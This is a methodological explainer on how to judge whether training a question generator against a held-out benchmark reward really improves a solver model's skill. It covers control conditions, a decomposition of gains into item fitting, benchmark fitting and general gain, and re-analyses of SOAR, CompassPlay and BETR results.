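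Even a gain on all four tests doesn't prove that the solver reasons better. If the starting solver often reaches its length limit before it states an answer, almost any training that teaches it to answer sooner will raise its scores in algebra, geometry and programming. The developer therefore also needs to know how much other kinds of training would have raised the scores.

### Controls

The developer can find out by training other solvers under different conditions and giving them the same tests:

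- **An untrained generator** uses the same prompt and format filter and writes the same number of questions. An advantage over it comes from training the generator, because both solvers practised on model-written questions.
- **A difficulty-rewarded generator** goes through similar training without any scores from the benchmark. An advantage over it comes from the held-out reward in particular.
- **Random rewards**, for either the generator or the solver, show how much of the gain requires informative feedback.
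- **Equal compute** means giving a cheaper method the GPU-hours it saved, for example through a longer run or more attempts per question.
- **Real questions**, written by people, show how much a solver can gain from good practice and how far that gain transfers.
- **Several seeds**, meaning repeated runs with different random numbers, show how much results vary by chance. The repeats should include new generators as well as new solvers. One of SOAR's three difficulty-rewarded generators failed, which repeated solver runs on a single generator's questions could not have revealed.

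A developer who can run only one extra condition should usually choose the untrained generator. It needs no generator training, and it shows whether that training was worthwhile.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains one generator with a held-out reward and another with a difficulty reward, then trains a separate solver on each generator's questions. The other algebra exam also has 400 questions.

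| Solver | Reward set | Test set | Other algebra exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Difficulty-rewarded generator | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Held-out-rewarded generator | 53% | 49% | 45% |
| Extra gain from the held-out reward | 8 points | 4 points | 0 points |

Let $D_R$, $D_T$ and $D_O$ be the extra gains on the reward set, the test set and the other exam. The gain on the reward set splits into three parts:

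$$D_R=\underbrace{(D_R-D_T)}_{\text{item fitting}}+\underbrace{(D_T-D_O)}_{\text{benchmark fitting}}+\underbrace{D_O}_{\text{general gain}}$$

Four of the eight points disappear on unseen questions, so they come from fitting individual reward questions. The other four also appear on the test set but disappear on the other exam, so they come from features that the whole reward benchmark shares. No points are left as evidence of better algebra in general.

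After practice, the solver from the held-out-rewarded generator gained five points on the other exam, and so did the solver from the control, which used the difficulty reward. The practice seems to have taught some algebra, and the held-out reward added nothing to it. Without the control, a developer could present the five-point gain as successful transfer.

The same improvement in skill can produce different gains on benchmarks of different difficulty. Going from 45% to 49% accuracy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.17. If the odds rose by the same factor on every benchmark, one where the control scores 90% would gain only 1.4 points, and one where it scores 5% would gain 0.8 points. On 400 questions, 0.8 points is about three more correct answers, which a developer could easily mistake for no transfer.

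Headroom affects the estimate of benchmark fitting but hardly affects the estimate of item fitting, because a random split makes the reward and test sets about equally difficult. In the example, the control scores 45% on every set, so headroom can't explain the missing gain. With real benchmarks, a developer should choose a transfer benchmark on which the control scores near the middle of the range.

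If exactly one of the two solvers is right on 20% of the questions in each set, the estimate of item fitting is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 10. The estimate of benchmark fitting is just as uncertain, and the general gain could be as high as 4 points. So the results fit 4 points of item fitting, 4 points of benchmark fitting and no general gain, but they also fit a general gain of 4 points with no benchmark fitting.

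The other exam would need about 1,000 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point gain. Detecting a four-point difference between the gains on two sets of questions would take about 2,000 questions in each set. The developer could combine several exams to get that many.

Testing on more questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If solvers trained in the same way differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points from this variation alone. Four runs per method would halve that error.

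### SOAR's questions on OlympiadBench

Sundaram and colleagues tested whether questions from SOAR, which trains copies of the solver to measure the generator's reward, also help on OlympiadBench. Like MATH and HARP, OlympiadBench contains competition mathematics, so this tests the same skill on another benchmark. For all three benchmarks, the researchers kept only problems that the original model had failed 128 times.

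The table shows the results after 50 training steps. Every solver except the original model also trained on hard problems from OlympiadBench. The generators received no reward from that benchmark.

| Training data added to the hard problems | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Gain in pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.2 | 5.8 ± 1.0 | – |
| Nothing added | 0.3 | 6.9 ± 2.7 | – |
| 128 questions, difficulty-rewarded generators | 0.4 | 9.1 ± 5.2 | +2.2 |
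| 128 questions, SOAR generators rewarded on MATH | 0.4 | 9.0 ± 4.0 | +2.1 |
| 128 questions, SOAR generators rewarded on HARP | 0.5 | 11.1 ± 2.9 | +4.2 |
| Promotion questions from MATH runs | 0.5 | 10.6 ± 2.7 | +3.7 |
| Promotion questions from HARP runs | 0.5 | 12.0 ± 3.0 | +5.1 |
| 128 real HARP questions | 0.5 | 10.6 ± 1.7 | +3.7 |
| 128 real MATH questions | 1.0 | 14.6 ± 1.4 | +7.7 |
| 6,750 real MATH questions | 0.9 | 13.1 ± 0.9 | +6.2 |

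The paper's main text and table disagree about which promotion questions produced the larger gain. The text gives +6 points for questions from MATH runs and +3 for those from HARP runs, while the table gives +3.7 and +5.1. The table's caption also says that questions from HARP runs transferred better, and a later comparison says that they beat the difficulty-rewarded generators' questions while those from MATH runs only matched them. The main text probably swaps the two sets, but its numbers don't quite match the table's even after switching them back, so the table is the safer source.

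The promoted solvers provide a cleaner test because neither their training nor the generator's reward had used OlympiadBench. They reached 9.9% on it after MATH runs and 11.7% after HARP runs, compared with 5.8% for the original model, so the benefit of SOAR's practice transferred to a new benchmark. The gains are still small in absolute terms. With a single attempt per problem, the promoted solvers got about one problem in 200 right.

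Whether the held-out reward caused the transfer is a separate question, and here the evidence is weak. The fairest comparison is between samples of 128 questions from each kind of trained generator:

| SOAR reward from | Lead over difficulty reward, same benchmark's test set | Lead on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | +5.0 | −0.1 |
| HARP | +1.6 | +2.0 |

Chance could explain both why the MATH result looks like benchmark fitting and why the HARP result looks like complete transfer. If the eight or more runs behind each OlympiadBench score were independent, each lead would have a standard error of over two points. The runs aren't fully independent, because several solvers practised on questions from the same generator.

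Training the generator had made its questions more reliably useful on MATH and HARP, but on OlympiadBench the learning curves for trained and untrained generators largely overlapped. The generators rewarded on HARP still reached the highest peak there. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that training the generator mainly makes its questions more useful within the benchmark's own domain. Much of the gain on OlympiadBench therefore probably came from practising on model-written questions, which the untrained generator could also supply.

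### Coding practice with a mathematics reward

*CompassPlay* rewards a practice task when its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of reference solutions. It tested its solvers on eight benchmarks. The control that rewarded tasks for difficulty used the same three random seeds. Another run trained the shared model only to solve tasks, with no reward for the tasks it wrote.

The scores are averages over 11 evaluations between steps 150 and 200, so they don't depend on picking a lucky checkpoint. The Minerva scores after training are calculated from the reported averages.

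| Benchmark | Starting model | Solve-only | Difficulty reward | Gradient reward | Lead over difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 40.0 | 46.8 | 49.9 ± 1.6 | 52.6 ± 0.2 | +2.7 |
| CRUXEval-I | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.6 ± 0.1 | 60.1 ± 0.3 | +0.5 |
| CRUXEval-O | 50.9 | 60.2 | 61.2 ± 0.5 | 62.6 ± 0.4 | +1.3 |
| **Coding average** | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | +1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 53.4 | 66.1 | 60.7 ± 2.6 | 63.3 ± 3.8 | +2.6 |
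| AMC23 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 43.9 ± 0.9 | 47.1 ± 6.6 | +3.2 |
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 78.3 | 77.0 ± 1.8 | 78.7 ± 2.0 | +1.7 |
| Minerva Math | 18.0 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 29.1 | +2.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.3 | 31.2 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 33.5 ± 1.6 | +3.1 |
| **Mathematics average** | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | +2.7 |

*CompassPlay* calls the mathematics benchmarks "out-of-domain". They are outside the domain of the practice tasks, which were all Python programs, but the generator's reward came from 32 problems in the MATH training set. MATH-500 therefore contains unseen questions from the reward benchmark, and the other four are different benchmarks in the same domain. A lead on these five benchmarks shows that the reward can steer coding practice towards mathematics, but it provides little evidence of transfer beyond the reward's domain.

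The coding benchmarks are better evidence of such transfer because no coding problem contributed to the reference gradient. They are still fairly close to the solver's practice tasks, though. CRUXEval involves predicting the input or output of a short Python function, which closely resembles two of the three types of practice task. LiveCodeBench is more demanding because it consists of competitive programming problems, and it is less likely to be contaminated because those problems were collected after the base model's training cutoff.

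The coding lead is also more reliable. If the runs are independent, the standard error is about 0.4 points for the coding lead and 1.8 points for the larger lead in mathematics. Three runs per method are still few for estimating these errors. Some of the lead also comes from extra compute, since the two rewards were much closer at equal compute.

The mathematics scores show no clear sign of fitting to MATH. Rewarding benchmark accuracy beat the difficulty reward by 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by an average of 2.7 points on the other four benchmarks. If the reward had mainly taught the solver MATH's own patterns, the lead should have been larger on MATH-500 than on the others. Results vary too much between runs to rule out moderate fitting to the benchmark, and estimating how much the solver fitted to the 32 reference problems would require its scores on those problems.

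The solve-only run scored 66.11 on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the reward problems, compared with 63.34 for the gradient reward. The higher score could easily be luck, because it comes from a single run and the three gradient-rewarded runs had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Still, these results give no evidence that the reward improved MATH-500 accuracy more than training the solver alone would have.

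The gradient-reward run scored 2.3 points higher than the solve-only run on the mathematics average, but about four fifths of that lead comes from AMC23, which has 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 0.6 points. In coding, the gradient-reward run scored higher on all three benchmarks, by 3.4 points on average.

In the solve-only run, one model both writes and solves the tasks, so learning to solve them also changes what it writes. The run therefore isn't quite a control with an untrained generator, but it does show how much the model improves without a generator reward. Training it only to solve Python tasks raised MATH-500 accuracy by nearly 13 points, though part of that rise may have come from better use of the answer format or recall of familiar problems.

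The published ablations change how the program computes and compares gradients, but none replaces the 32 MATH solutions with a control, such as history texts or solutions paired with the wrong problems. If such a control produced the same coding gains, the reward would be helping for some reason other than its mathematical content, perhaps by favouring cleanly written tasks.

### Matching pretraining data to one benchmark or many

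Neither experiment varied how many benchmarks supplied the reward. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also adapts a model's training data to chosen benchmarks, but its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects existing web documents for pretraining instead of writing questions.

BETR converts benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into embeddings. For each benchmark example, it ranks the documents by similarity, and a document's score is its best rank for any example. BETR then trains a small classifier to predict which documents score in the top 10% and uses it to rate the whole collection. The researchers usually kept the best-rated tenth of the text and trained new models on it.

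In one experiment, researchers targeted ten standard benchmarks one at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the data selected for each. The table shows some of the results.

| Target | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 49.8 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 58.1 |
| MMLU | 47.2 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
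| TriviaQA | 43.7 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 37.0 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten together | 49.7 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

Each selection gave the best or tied-for-best result on its target benchmark, and often improved results on related benchmarks too. Targeting ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also helped on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which test knowledge. Targeting WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, helped on LAMBADA but left MMLU close to the 25% expected from guessing. A companion experiment without selection averaged 56.0, and five of the ten single-benchmark models scored below that.

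Targeting ten benchmarks together avoided most of these losses within the ten, but not outside them. In larger runs, on 1.4 trillion tokens, the researchers also tested the models on 39 other benchmarks.

| How the documents were chosen | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
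| DCLM-Baseline, a general quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with the quality filter, targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1 points. Reporting only the ten would have hidden that loss. Targeting the 39 instead beat the filter by 0.2 points on the ten, and by 0.7 points with a second web collection. Broad targeting therefore preserved general performance and may have improved it slightly. The filter's designers had chosen its example documents partly by testing the results on benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

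In two random orderings of the 39 target benchmarks, performance on the ten untargeted benchmarks didn't improve as the number of targets increased from one to five, but improved steadily as more were added. If question generators behave similarly, combining two or three reward benchmarks may do little for general skill.

The study also helps separate item fitting from benchmark fitting. Selecting documents to match the benchmarks' training questions gave an average of 62.3, almost the same as the 62.4 from matching the test questions themselves. The gains therefore came from what the training and test questions had in common. Testing on unseen questions from the same benchmark can't distinguish such gains from general skill.

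Training on generated questions may hurt performance on other benchmarks less than BETR's data selection did. BETR's models learned everything from the selected documents, so discarding nine tenths of the text also removed knowledge they might have needed. A solver in a question-generation system has already been pretrained and usually changes much less while practicing on the generated questions.

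### Different benchmarks or different skills?

If a gain disappears on another algebra exam, the reason may be a difference in what the two benchmarks test more than a problem with the generator. For instance, the exam might focus on inequalities while the reward benchmark contains mostly equations.

The objection is sometimes right. The same data may affect scores very differently on two benchmarks that supposedly both measure language understanding or knowledge. Benchmarks also differ in how much their scores can improve with better data. In BETR's results, targeted selection reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, compared with using the whole collection.

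To check whether the other exam is a fair test of the generator, the developer can train a solver on real algebra questions and measure the gain on both benchmarks. If real questions raise the score on the reward benchmark by five points and on the other exam by four, good algebra practice evidently helps on both. If the generator's questions then raise the first score by five points and the second by none, the generator has a problem that the choice of exam can't explain. If real questions don't raise the second score either, the exam is a poor test of the generator, and the developer needs another one.

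SOAR's published results allow a rough version of this check. The table shows gains in pass@32 over solvers that practised only on each benchmark's hard problems.

| Added practice questions | Gain on MATH | Gain on OlympiadBench | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 real MATH questions | 12.2 | 7.7 | 63% |
| 6,750 real MATH questions | 12.4 | 6.2 | 50% |
| Difficulty-rewarded generators | 4.5 | 2.2 | 49% |
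| SOAR promotion questions from MATH runs | 9.3 | 3.7 | 40% |
| SOAR generators rewarded on MATH | 9.5 | 2.1 | 22% |

Real MATH questions helped substantially on OlympiadBench, so the two benchmarks measure related skills. A difference in headroom doesn't explain much either, because solvers without added questions scored similarly on both, 9.6% on MATH and 6.9% on OlympiadBench. SOAR's questions kept a smaller share of their gain on OlympiadBench than the real questions did, as one would expect if the reward had partly fitted the generators to MATH.

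The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive. The share for SOAR's generators would rise from 22% to 50% if their OlympiadBench gain were 2.7 points higher, and the standard error of that gain is at least about 1.8 points. The training schedules also differed. On MATH, solvers practised on the added questions before the hard problems, while on OlympiadBench they practised on both together.

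The developer should choose the transfer benchmark and run the real-question check before seeing the generator's results. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to decide that a benchmark measures a different skill only after the solver has failed on it. If practice on real algebra questions doesn't transfer between two algebra exams, the reward benchmark measures something narrower than algebra, and the developer should describe any gain as an improvement on the kind of question in that benchmark, regardless of what the generator did.
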